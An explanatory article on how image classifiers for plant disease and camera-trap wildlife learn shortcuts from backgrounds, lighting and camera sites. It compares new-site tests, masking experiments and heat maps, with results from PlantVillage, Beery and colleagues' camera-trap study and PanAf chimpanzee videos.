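# Detecting spurious features with concept localization: evidence from plant disease and camera-trap models

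## Spurious features and the two ways of looking for them

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into fixed categories, such as mammal species or tomato leaf diseases. Ecologists and plant scientists use classifiers because cameras now produce far more photographs than people can review. Some classifiers have scored very well in their developers' tests but much worse on photographs from another farm or forest. Often the model had learned about the background, the lighting or the camera's position, and little about the leaf or the animal.

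A *spurious feature* is something in the input photograph that predicts the label (the category a person assigned to the photograph) in the collected data but has no lasting connection to what the label means. If a project happens to photograph most of its coyotes beside one boulder, the boulder is a spurious feature for "coyote". A model that relies on such a feature takes a *shortcut*. The data can contain a spurious feature without the model taking a shortcut, since a model may ignore the boulder even if using it would have raised its score.

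Researchers look for shortcuts in two ways. They can test the model on new photographs in which the spurious feature no longer goes with the label, to see whether the score falls. Or they can examine the model itself. Some methods produce a *heat map* of the image regions that contributed to the output. Others identify a *concept*, a nameable thing such as stripes or palm leaves, that the model responded to. *Concept localization* means showing both at once. Taking new photographs requires time and travel, whereas an explanation needs only the model and existing images, so in principle it could come first.

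### What a photograph gives away

A camera trap is a camera that ecologists fix in one place and that takes a picture when something warm or moving passes. The same tree, rock and angle of view therefore recur across its pictures. Any such feature that identifies the place is a *site cue*. Most site cues are in the background, where a person can point to them.

*Capture bias* is harder to locate in an image. It is a link between the label and the conditions in which the picture was taken (camera, light, blur, colour cast). *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) traces it to the device and to the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022), a study of a popular collection of leaf photographs, adds that these conditions affect the object as well as the background, so cutting out the leaf does not remove the effect of the lighting.

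In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve well-known image collections a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. On cropped images of cars from five collections, it reached 61%, against 20% by chance. Part of that accuracy came from the choice of cars, since one collection favoured side views and another racing cars, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of cameras and lighting. But it does show that cropping to the object can leave features that identify the collection. More recently, *SNAP* (2025) reported significant capture bias in common vision datasets, in the camera settings for aperture, shutter speed and light sensitivity.

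### How a classifier learns, and how developers score it

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers. A neural network, the usual kind of classifier, passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce one score per category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Developers start the network with largely arbitrary internal weights, feed it labelled photographs, measure how far its scores are from the labels (the *loss*), and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many thousands of these steps, they run the network on photographs they held back and measure its accuracy, the share it classifies correctly.

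The training loss does not distinguish relevant features, such as a coyote's ears, from spurious ones, such as a boulder. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives this as the reason models can learn shortcuts. It adds that they often do so because the spurious feature may be easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one. Both reasons apply to a camera trap at night, where the boulder is in the same place in every frame while the animal is blurred and at a different angle each time.

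The test result depends heavily on which photographs the developers hold back. In a *random-split test*, they draw these photographs at random from the same collection as the training images. In a *new-site test*, they use photographs from places, cameras or collections absent from training. Fergus (2026) explains in *Standing on Open Shoulders* why the random split is a poor default for camera traps. One passing animal sets off a burst of near-identical frames, and the same background recurs for months or years, so the test set contains many near-copies of training images. Fergus kept each group of look-alikes on one side of the split, but 16–18% of the validation and test images still shared a camera framing with some training image.

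Camera-trap researchers have for years used the better test, which divides the data by camera location. The iWildCam contests from 2018 to 2021 all did this, according to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021). *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models that must work in changed conditions, has two tests. The first uses 8,154 images that the training cameras took on other days, so no burst of images is split between training and test, but the backgrounds are the same. The second uses 42,791 images from 48 cameras that contributed nothing to training.

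*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general case against the random split. It brings together failures that different fields had called "dataset bias", "covariate shift" or "the Clever Hans effect", and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions. In its example, a small network was trained on drawings in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position. At least three rules fitted the original data (shape, number of white pixels, and position), and no test that kept the original layout could distinguish them.

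*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fails on new data. The 2024 survey requires only that the model rely on a feature that is irrelevant to the task as intended. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a rule based on water could work at many lakes and fail only when a waterbird appears away from water. The survey calls such a link world-induced, and contrasts it with a sampling-induced one, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. The survey's definition is more useful for judging explanations, because they are meant to reveal what a model relies on before it fails a test.

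### Two cameras and two animals

Suppose that camera A photographs 90 coyotes and 10 bobcats, and camera B photographs 10 coyotes and 90 bobcats. These numbers are invented, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows both animals at sites in the American Southwest where some cameras use infrared light and others use a white flash.

A model that responds only to scenery learns to answer "coyote" at camera A and "bobcat" at camera B. It is right 90% of the time at each, so it also scores 90% on a random split. Its developers then test it on photographs from camera C, which has photographed the two animals equally often. The scenery there carries no information about which animal is present, so the model scores 50% whatever mixture of answers it gives.

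We can call that the scenery model. A second model, the tint model, ignores the background and uses the color of the fur. Camera A's flash gives fur a warm cast and camera B's a cold one, and the tint model predicts "coyote" for warm fur and "bobcat" for cold fur. Like the scenery model, it scores 90% on the random split and 50% at camera C, whose flash gives every animal the same cast. The two models have identical accuracy, although the tint model relies on the animal's body, as its developers would hope.

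A model that responds to ears and tails, and is right 85% of the time at every camera, would score lower than both shortcut models on the random split. A developer who chose the model with the highest score would therefore choose one that relies on a shortcut.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, trained a model much like the tint model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They chose 22 settings of JPEG compression, assigned one at random to each category, and recompressed a controlled share of each category's training images with its setting. The compression leaves largely invisible traces across the whole picture. When the link between setting and category was strong, accuracy dropped noticeably on ordinary test images but rose on test images that carried the same link. A random-split test would have shown only the rise. *Camera Bias in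 a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) describes an even cleaner design, using 3,090 photographs of batch codes on shampoo bottles, taken in one room under controlled light and cropped tightly so that almost no scenery is visible. Leaving out chosen combinations of camera and label makes the camera correlate with the label.

In the original 200 photographs, the scenery model misclassifies all 10 bobcats at A and all 10 coyotes at B, and makes no other errors. Breaking the score down by camera and species reveals this pattern without new fieldwork. But someone must first suspect the camera, and the breakdown cannot show whether scenery or tint causes the errors, because both change together.

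A new-site test can also miss a spurious feature. If camera C had photographed 90 coyotes and 10 bobcats in front of scenery much like camera A's, the scenery model would have scored 90% again and passed.

### Four questions

The two invented models make it possible to separate four questions that discussions of shortcuts often run together.

| Question | Kind of check | Scenery model | Tint model |
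|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cue in the data? | Predict the label from the cue alone | Yes: 90% from scenery | Yes: 90% from tint |
| Does the model use it? | Change the cue, keep the rest, compare outputs | Answer changes with the background | Answer changes with the colour of the fur |
| Where does the model look? | Heat map | At the background | At the animal |
| What does it see there? | Concept method | A rock or a tree | A colour cast |

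One can check the data without a trained classifier of the kind under suspicion, either by training a crude model on the cue alone, as Noyan did with eight background pixels per leaf photograph, or by computing a measure of association. Stojnić and colleagues used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. The invented cameras and species would give 0.8, while JPEG settings and categories in the most used version of ImageNet give 0.047. Stojnić and colleagues warn that the absolute value is hard to interpret, but 0.8 would be extreme compared with the values they measured.

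A model does not necessarily use a cue that is present in its training data. The clearest evidence comes from text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same pairs of sentences to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In that data, the word "never" tends to appear with the label "contradiction". To find out whether a model used such cues, they first looked at examples where the cue was present but its usual label was wrong, like the bobcats at camera A. Then they had another language model remove the cue while keeping the meaning, and measured how much the output changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they tested, and RoBERTa relied on six.

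The editing step matters because photographs or sentences that contain a cue can differ in other ways from those that lack it. Ravuru and Srivastava raise this objection to *SpurLens* (2025), which compares a model's accuracy on images that happen to contain a cue with its accuracy on images that don't. For pictures, the counterpart of editing is a *masking test*, which measures the model's output after someone removes or replaces the object or the background. The test shows only whether the model relies on the part that was changed. Greying out the background does not change the tint model's output, and this could easily be mistaken for proof that the model has learned to recognize the animal.

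A test at a new site should accompany these checks, but it measures more broadly whether the learned rule holds elsewhere. A low score does not identify the cause of the failure, which may be the scenery, the flash, the season or a species that looks different in the new region.

Asking where a model looks means asking which pixels contributed most to its output. A heat map highlights those pixels. It would highlight the rocks for the scenery model but the fur for both the tint model and the anatomy model, so it could not distinguish those two. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports the same ambiguity in bird classifiers, whose heat maps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species. Colour, texture and beak shape all occupy the same few pixels, and only a method that identifies the concept can show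 which of them affected the output.

Tests on new data exposed several of the best-known shortcuts in plant and wildlife models, but only after the high scores had been published. Localization would have given an earlier warning only if it had worked on the images the developers already had, made sense to someone who did not yet know about the shortcut, and pointed to a feature the model relied on. An explanation that points to a spurious feature the model does not use is a *false alarm*. By these criteria, a heat map has a fair chance of catching the scenery model. It would miss the tint model, and a concept method would catch that one only if it could pick out a colour cast and a person could recognize it as one.

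## How plant disease photographs gave away their labels

PlantVillage is a public collection of about 54,000 photographs of single leaves. Each is labeled with a crop and either a disease or "healthy", which gives 38 classes. Noyan described the collection in 2022 as the largest and most studied for plant disease, and found that most papers based on it reported accuracies above 98%.

### Making the collection

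According to *An open access repository of images on plant health* (Hughes and Salathé, 2015), two technicians took most of the repository's pictures at agricultural research stations in the United States. They picked leaves from field trials in which the crop had a single disease, laid each leaf on grey or black paper, and photographed it outdoors with a compact camera in automatic mode. They usually took four to seven pictures of a leaf, rotating it between shots. The team then cropped away much of the paper and turned every leaf so that its tip pointed up. Plant pathologists made the diagnoses and had often infected the plants themselves, so the labels are probably reliable.

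All the leaves from one trial had the same disease, and the technicians probably photographed them in one session, on the same paper and in the same light. The paper and the light would then predict the disease. Hughes and Salathé worked in both strong sun and cloud because farmers would take pictures in all weathers. But overall variety doesn't break the link if one disease was photographed on sunny days and another on cloudy ones. Noyan recommends holding such conditions constant or randomizing them, the usual remedy in the statistics of experiments. For PlantVillage, that could have meant mixing leaves from several trials and photographing them in random order.

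The crop is another spurious feature, because five of the 14 crops have only one class each. Every orange leaf has citrus greening, every squash leaf has powdery mildew, and all the blueberry, raspberry and soybean leaves are healthy. Together these crops supply 14,305 images, or 26% of the collection. A model can classify all of these images correctly by recognizing the crop. Such a model would learn nothing about citrus greening and would diagnose it in a healthy orange leaf too.

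### From 99% to 31%

Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained neural networks on the collection and separated the training and test images more carefully than many later users did. For 41,112 of the 54,306 images, they had records of which pictures showed the same leaf, and they kept all the pictures of each leaf in the same set. They had no such records for the other 13,194 images, so some leaves may still have appeared in both sets. Their best network classified 99.35% of the test images correctly.

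Without this grouping, a random split puts near-copies of training images in the test set, as it does with camera-trap bursts. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) gives this as one reason to treat its own 99.87% on PlantVillage maize leaves as optimistic. It also found near-duplicates of its PlantVillage training images in a separately published maize collection. The classifier correctly labelled all 800 near-duplicates in a sample as diseased. Using that collection as an independent test would have meant retesting the model largely on its training images.

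Mohanty and colleagues suspected that their networks might have learned the biases of the collection instead of the diseases. To check, they trained and tested networks on the images in colour, in greyscale, and with the backgrounds removed. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a class's images a model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The best network scored 0.9934 in colour, 0.9800 in greyscale and 0.9925 without backgrounds. The script that removed the backgrounds also corrected colour casts, which were "very strong" in some subsets.

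Mohanty and colleagues trained a new network on cut-out leaves, and it did almost as well without the paper behind the leaves and the most obvious tints. This shows that the leaf was enough to reach a high score, but not that the colour network had ignored the paper and tints. To find out what the colour network relied on, they would have had to alter the images they showed to that same network. The cut-out leaves also kept their blur, shadows and outlines.

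They then ran the equivalent of a new-site test on two small sets of images from agricultural extension services and other trusted online sources. Accuracy fell to 31.40% on 121 images and 31.69% on 119. Guessing at random among 38 classes would give 2.6%. With so few images, the margin of error on 31.40% runs from about 24% to 40%. The figures also slightly overstate accuracy, because each comes from the network that did best on that set.

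The network that did best on the set of 121 images was trained on cut-out leaves, without the grey or black paper behind them. It still misclassified about two images in three, so reliance on the paper cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy.

The preprint's abstract included the 31.4% accuracy and a call for more diverse training data. The journal abstract omits both but keeps the 99.35% accuracy and the claim of a clear path to smartphone diagnosis. The journal article lists the drop in accuracy first among its limitations, so the result was public from the start, though not where most readers would look.

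The article also displays the activity in one network's first layers for an apple leaf with rust, an early attempt to show what a network responds to. It presents the bright patches at the lesions as evidence that the network has learned to respond to diseased spots. But the first layers of an image network generally respond to small contrasts of colour and brightness, so dark spots on a green leaf would stand out there whether or not the later layers used them for the diagnosis.

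### Eight pixels from the border

Mohanty and colleagues expected that more, and more varied, data would be enough to raise the accuracy substantially. Noyan objected that a drop this large might come from a bias in the collection, and that adding more images of the same kind would not help if so.

To test for such a bias, Noyan reduced every PlantVillage image to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side, which make up less than 0.1% of the background. Noyan then trained a random forest, a simple model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the class from those pixels. With the software's default settings and a random split of 80% for training and 20% for testing, the forest classified 49.0% of the test images correctly.

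As a control, Noyan ran the same test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits centred on uniform backgrounds. The forest scored 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. This shows that the procedure doesn't produce high scores when the border carries no information. The control is fairly easy to pass, though, because the border of an MNIST image hardly varies. Leaf photographs taken in random order would have been a harder test.

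Two details of the procedure probably inflate the 49.0%. Noyan does not mention keeping pictures of the same leaf together when dividing them into training and test sets, so the forest could often have matched a test image to another shot of the same leaf, on the same paper and in the same light. In the corn and squash pictures, some of the eight border pixels probably show leaf instead of background, because those leaves were too large for the frame and the technicians photographed sections of them. These two crops make up only about a tenth of the collection, though, so they cannot account for most of the result.

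Noyan also tested whether removing the background removes the bias, using blur as the example. Given only a single number for how blurred each image was, a forest classifier identified the class 11.7% of the time on the original images, 10.8% on the backgrounds and 10.0% on the cut-out leaves. Guessing would be right 2.6% of the time, so Noyan concluded that the bias remains after the background is removed.

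The comparison is too generous, because the 2.6% figure assumes that all classes are equally common. PlantVillage has 5,507 images of orange leaves with citrus greening and 152 of healthy potato leaves. A program that ignored the picture and always answered "orange, citrus greening" would be right 10.1% of the time. A forest without useful information would probably do worse, because it would spread its guesses across many classes, so blur may well reveal something about the label. Still, these scores are weak evidence compared with 49.0%, which is far above any reasonable baseline. The colour casts that Mohanty and colleagues had to correct are better evidence that capture bias affects how the leaf itself looks. Blur is also hard to show on a heat map, because it has no particular location in the image.

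### Available and used

Noyan's experiment shows that the cue is in the data, but not that any particular disease classifier uses it. A network trained on whole images can also learn from lesions, leaf shape and veins, and might rely little on the border.

Those pixels alone also could not explain an accuracy of 99%, since the random forest that used them was wrong about half the time. Noyan points out that the full background and the light on the leaf would reveal more about the label, but this doesn't show how much of that information a given network uses. Other researchers examined a network itself and found that it relied on the background in images of sugar beet leaves.

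Masking parts of the test images directly tests whether a trained network relies on the background. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, ran this test on a 20,638-image subset of PlantVillage covering tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. They showed the same network 3,109 test images in three conditions: unaltered, with the background blacked out, and with the leaf blacked out.

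| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% |
| Leaf only | 96.62% |
| Background only | 23.58% |

They summarize the result in a Background Bias Coefficient, which is the accuracy lost when only the background remains, divided by the original accuracy:

(98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

Values closer to 1 are meant to indicate that the network depends less on the background. Molhi and colleagues conclude that about 76% of the network's predictive capability comes from the leaf.

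That reading does not fit their own figures. The leaf alone preserves 98% of the original accuracy and the background alone preserves 24%, which adds up to more than 100%. The two parts of the picture carry overlapping information, so the coefficient cannot show how much each contributes to the original accuracy. It measures how well the network does with only the background, and a network might do fairly well at that and still ignore the background whenever a leaf is visible.

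The scale is also misleading at its upper end, because a network that had learned nothing from backgrounds would still sometimes guess correctly. If it guessed evenly among the 15 classes, it would score 6.7% on background-only images and have a coefficient of 0.93. If it always chose the largest class, which has 3,209 images, it would score about 15.5% and have a coefficient of 0.84. The 23.58% is only eight points above what a network could score this way without any information from the picture.

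Even those eight points may not come from the background. Molhi and colleagues acknowledge that blacking out a leaf still leaves its outline, which can reveal the crop and sometimes the disease. The largest class, for example, is tomato yellow leaf curl virus, which deforms the leaf. The masks can also miss parts of the leaf, because the software recognizes leaf tissue by fixed ranges of colour and brightness. Molhi and colleagues warn that this may fail on leaves that are not green or are badly discoloured. When it fails, a brown lesion can end up in the "background" image, and a model that correctly diagnoses the disease from that lesion will appear biased.

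The network's unusual training matters more for judging earlier work. Molhi and colleagues first trained it in the usual way, to an accuracy of 99.13%. They then trained it further on equal shares of original images, cut-out leaves, and leaves on backgrounds of blurred noise, so that the background would stop being useful. They report results for the three conditions only after this second stage. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 0.762 how much the extra training helped, or how much the many networks trained without it depend on the background.

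A more informative test would place a leaf from one class on the background of another and count how often the model's answer matches the background's class. Molhi and colleagues leave realistic substitutions of this kind for future work. Even these would not detect a network that, like the invented tint model, uses the light on the object itself. *Classification of wheat diseases using deep learning networks* describes a classifier that reached 97.05% on field and glasshouse images of wheat. Its developers used image masks to check that it based its answers on the right information, but this check has the same limit.

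### Cutting out the lesions

In *Plant disease identification from individual lesions and spots using deep learning*, Barbedo (2019) started with 1,567 images covering 79 diseases in 14 crops. About 40% of the images came from real field conditions. Barbedo blacked out the backgrounds by hand and also cut the leaves into 46,409 smaller images of single lesions or diseased areas. He trained separate networks for each crop on the original images, the images without backgrounds, and the lesion images. The average accuracy was 94% on lesions and 82% on whole images, with or without the background.

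The two identical averages of 82% suggest that the background made no difference. The results for individual crops contradict this:

| Crop | With background | Without background | Lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Citrus | 79% | 62% | 96% |
| Common bean | 83% | 95% | 94% |
| Passion fruit | 50% | 90% | 80% |

In cassava, the pictures of each disease tended to come from a single location, and Barbedo concludes that the network probably used the background to tell the diseases apart. Removing the background took away this helpful cue. In passion fruit and common bean, the background was mostly clutter, and removing it helped the network find the symptoms. These effects cancelled out in the average, which shows how an average over many classes can hide a shortcut in one of them. The results for single crops are rough, since there were only 37 original images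 of cassava and 40 of passion fruit.

Even with the background removed from the bean pictures, leaving only diseased and healthy leaf tissue, the network misclassified 20% of the powdery mildew lesions. Barbedo attributes this partly to the lighting, which was similar in pictures of many other diseases, so the network sometimes associated the light with the wrong disease.

Part of the improvement to 94% may come from how Barbedo divided the images into training and test sets. Each photograph produced about 30 lesion images on average, and Barbedo does not mention keeping images from the same leaf in the same set. A network could therefore have been tested on lesions from leaves it had trained on. Barbedo did check whether the gain came from having more training images, by cutting the training set back to its original size. Accuracy was still 91%, so the number of images was not the main reason,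 but this check does not rule out overlap between the sets. Barbedo does not claim that the networks would be robust in practice.

### Mixing laboratory and field pictures

Adding pictures from farms, an obvious remedy, can introduce a new spurious feature. Ferentinos extended PlantVillage to 58 classes in 2018 and reported an accuracy of 99.53%. Noyan counted 28 classes with only laboratory pictures, 18 with only field pictures, and 12 with both. A model that can tell a plain background from a field can therefore rule out 18 classes for every laboratory picture and 28 for every field picture without using any symptom. Noyan expected the network to do this. But the images were not public, and Noyan relied on Ferentinos's description of how they were collected, so again the cue was available but nobody had shown that the network used it.

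In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) made the problem easier to see by marking each of 111,307 images as laboratory or field. For their experiments, they drew a more balanced set of 28,482 images, although some classes were still mostly laboratory images because field images are scarce. Seven models trained on both kinds had F1 scores between 87.9 and 92.9 out of 100 on the combined test, but these scores mostly reflected the easier laboratory images. Scored separately, the same models reached 92.0 to 97.2 on laboratory images and only 68.7 to 78.4 on field images.

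### Laboratory to field in 2026

Ten years after the study by Mohanty and colleagues, classifiers trained only on laboratory pictures still fail on most pictures from elsewhere. *TinyCNN* (Ho-Lam and Nguyen, 2026) and *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) both trained classifiers on PlantVillage and tested them on PlantDoc, a small collection of plant photographs with natural, cluttered backgrounds. The table shows their results alongside the older ones and those from AgriPath. The F1 scores give every class equal weight, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracies.

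| Study | Model | Measure | Laboratory images | Outside or field images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | GoogLeNet | Accuracy | 99.35% | 31.69% |
| Ho-Lam and Nguyen | MobileNetV2 | Accuracy | 99.77% | 28.57% |
| Nalwanga and colleagues | ResNet-18 | F1 | 98.91 | 11.46 |
| Mooraj and colleagues | ResNet-50 | F1 | 96.7 | 4.3 |
| Mooraj and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | F1 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

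The last model in the table answers in text and was first trained on a very large body of images and writing. Of the seven models that Mooraj and colleagues trained on laboratory images alone, it did best on field photographs, but its score of 24.6 is still far too low for a farmer to rely on. In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 945 field photographs of potato leaves in three classes. They found that transformers, a newer type of network, held up better than the convolutional networks that most earlier studies used. They were most encouraged by CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions and needed no training on leaves. On the 65 classes of AgriPath, however, a CLIP model used without training on leaves had an F1 of only 14.3.

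More varied data helps, though less than Mohanty and colleagues hoped. Nalwanga and colleagues combined six collections from three continents, for a total of 167,427 images. Their crop-first model, which identifies the crop before the disease, scored 12.88 on PlantDoc after training on PlantVillage alone and 39.64 after training on the combined collection. They present this as a partial recovery due to more diverse data, but the combined collection includes PlantDoc's own training images, so PlantDoc was no longer unseen. The same kind of model scored 58.09 after training on PlantDoc alone, so about 2,000 images from the right setting helped more than the much larger combined collection. The combined collection has more classes to confuse, which may explain some of the difference.

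Mooraj and colleagues similarly found that four of their seven models did better on field images when trained without laboratory images than when trained on both kinds.

These drops don't prove that a model relied on the paper or the light. Mooraj and colleagues also trained models only on field images and tested them on laboratory images, where the leaf should be easy to see against a plain background. Those models scored only between 10.6 and 20.7, even though they could not have learned to rely on laboratory conditions. They may have picked up shortcuts from the field images, or never learned what a flat, isolated leaf looks like. Some classes also come mostly from one setting, so a model trained only on the other had little chance to learn them.

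Ho-Lam and Nguyen used heat maps to look for the cause. In the PlantDoc examples they show, more than 80% of the heat falls outside the leaf, even in some pictures that the model classified correctly. They take this as a sign that the models had partly learned to recognize how PlantVillage pictures were taken. However, they show few examples, and they call the measure a qualitative diagnostic because it depends on how well the software outlines the leaf. PlantDoc photographs also lack the paper background of PlantVillage pictures, so heat on the soil and neighbouring leaves shows only that unfamiliar clutter affected the output. That could also happen to a model that had relied on the lesions throughout its training. Heat maps of the original PlantVillage images would be better evidence of what the model had learned from them, and its developers could have made those maps before they had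 any pictures from farms.

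## How camera-trap models learned the site

A heat or motion sensor triggers a camera trap, so no photographer selects the animal or frames each shot, and the images avoid some of the habits that shaped PlantVillage. But people still choose where to put the camera, and each place has its own animals. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 546 cameras and found that the two most common species at a camera accounted for about 71% of its images on average. A model that recognizes the site can therefore often name the species without using any of the animal's features.

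Noyan recommended randomizing the conditions for leaves, but camera-trap researchers cannot do this because they do not control which animals appear at which camera. They can only test the model on images from cameras left out of its training data.

### Ten known cameras and nine new ones

In the best-known test of this kind, Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal and one for empty frames. Because all the cameras were in one region, the species stayed much the same from camera to camera while the scenery changed. They randomly chose nine locations for testing only and one for deciding when to stop training. The training images came from the other ten.

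At those ten cameras, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. They alternated days because vegetation and species change with the seasons, and splitting the data at a single date would have added those changes to the comparison. They had 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from the known sites and 23,275 from the new ones.

The first network was trained on whole photographs that contained animals. The second was then trained on crops, made from rectangles that paid online workers had drawn around each animal. The table shows the share of test images each network misclassified.

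| Input | Known sites | New sites | Gap in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
| Animal crops | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |

Errors more than doubled at new sites with either kind of input. Beery and colleagues checked several possible explanations. Including empty frames as a sixteenth class hardly changed the whole-image errors (20.83% at familiar sites and 41.08% at new ones), so having to decide whether an animal was present did not explain the increase. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so they thought the mix was probably not the cause either.

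More pictures from the same cameras did not close the gap. The crop network's accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them. Adding cameras beyond the second made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected that far more than ten would help.

### How much of the gap is scenery?

Cropping removes most of the background, so the results for crops should help show how much the background matters, but they can be read in two ways. Cropping nearly halved the gap in error rate between familiar and new sites, from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, which suggests that scenery caused about half of it. In relative terms, though, the gap grew, because the crop network's error rate was 140% higher at new sites than at familiar ones, while the whole-image network's was only 115% higher.

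The readings conflict because cropping enlarges the animal as well as removing scenery. The network received every picture at 299 by 299 pixels, so a distant bobcat covers only a small patch of a whole photograph but fills a crop. This closer view should help everywhere, and errors did fall by 57% at the known sites, where the familiar scenery is unlikely to have hurt accuracy. If the closer view had removed the same proportion of errors at the new sites, the error there would have dropped from 41.04% to about 17.5%. It dropped only to 19.56%, so under this assumption removing the scenery explains none of the improvement. If the closer view instead removes the same number of errors per hundred pictures everywhere, removing the scenery accounts for the other 10.6 points of the drop at the new sites. The experiment cannot show which assumption is right.

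Besides different scenery, a new site may have a different flash, and animals pass the camera at different distances and angles. Beery and colleagues counted lighting as part of a new environment and did not try to separate it from the background. The errors they illustrate would be easy to make against any background. In one burst of crops from a new site, the network classified a bobcat as a cat in all three frames. In another, it classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon.

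As with Mohanty and colleagues' cut-out leaves, a separately trained network classified the crops, so we cannot tell from its score what the whole-image network relied on. Later descriptions of the experiment are sometimes more definite. Fergus, for example, cites it as showing that tests at known cameras overstate accuracy largely because models learn to exploit the repeated background. The overstatement is well established and the background is a plausible cause, but the experiment did not isolate the background's effect.

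Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, went a step further with the same collection. They trained networks on whole images, on crops, and on crops from which a segmentation program had erased the remaining background. These are the average accuracies of the three types of network they tried:

| Input | Known sites | New site | Gap in percentage points |
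|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 |
| Crops | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 |
| Crops without background | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 |

In these results, cropping narrows the gap by both measures, since the relative increase in errors also falls, from about 186% to 120%. This is better evidence that the wider scene matters. Erasing the rest of the scenery did not narrow the gap further, so something other than visible background probably accounts for the remaining gap. Neither conclusion is secure, because the new-site figures come from a single camera, which Beery and colleagues had set aside for deciding when to stop training, and because the segmentation program began to fail on infrared pictures and small animals.

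Vyskočil and Picek's comparison of nine networks on whole images also shows that accuracy at known sites can be a misleading guide to accuracy at a new one. ResNeXt-50 had the highest accuracy of the nine at the known sites (86.8%) but the lowest at the new site (35.8%). The network with the highest accuracy at the new site (60.4%) ranked eighth at the known sites.

### Chimpanzees and empty scenes

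Blacking out an animal leaves a hole in the shape of the animal, and Molhi and colleagues had the same problem with leaves. Camera-trap studies can avoid this problem because the same camera also records the scene when no animal is there. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,070 fifteen-second videos of wild chimpanzees, each paired with a video of the empty scene from the same camera. The footage comes from 389 cameras in 14 national parks in six African countries.

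The labels are 14 classes of behaviour, such as feeding or travelling. All the animals are chimpanzees, so a shortcut would link the place to the animal's behaviour. Brookes and colleagues trained some networks on the chimpanzee videos and others on the empty ones, giving each empty video the labels of its paired chimpanzee video. They then tested both groups on chimpanzee videos, although the second group's training footage contained no chimpanzees.

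The researchers split the data in two ways, one with the same cameras in the training and test sets and the other with different cameras in each. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a network ranks videos that show a behaviour above those that don't. A program that used only the frequency of each behaviour, and no video, scored about 15.

| Network | Training videos | Known cameras | New cameras |
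|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 | Chimpanzee | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | Empty scene | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| MViT-V2 | Chimpanzee | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| MViT-V2 | Empty scene | 32.7 | 24.0 |

Brookes and colleagues report that background alone gives about 65% of normal performance. That ratio overstates the background's contribution, because the program given no video already scored 15 points. Above that baseline, the empty scenes gave about half the improvement that the chimpanzee videos gave at known cameras, which is still a large share for footage without the animal.

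Some of this information carried over to new cameras, where the empty-scene networks beat the program without video by about 6 and 9 points, compared with 17 and 18 at known cameras. So at least half of the information in the scenery was specific to the camera. The rest is easy to explain, since chimpanzees climb where there are trees and travel along paths. These links will often hold at a new site, as will the link between waterbirds and water.

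The empty scenes show that the cue is available, but not how much the networks trained on chimpanzee videos used it. Brookes and colleagues tried a remedy that gives better evidence of this. During training, they subtracted the network's internal response to the empty video from its response to the chimpanzee video, gradually phasing this out. At new cameras, the 3D ResNet-50 improved from 30.9 to 36.3 and the MViT-V2 from 35.3 to 39.0.

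Brookes and colleagues also tried the opposite of subtraction, joining the features from an empty-scene network to those from a chimpanzee network. At new cameras this raised the 3D ResNet-50 to 39.2, more than subtraction had, and the MViT-V2 to 38.1. The gain from subtraction looks like evidence that the original networks had relied too much on scenery, but adding scene features helped too. A separate description of the scene may help a network discount the scenery or make better use of it, and the gains don't show which happened.

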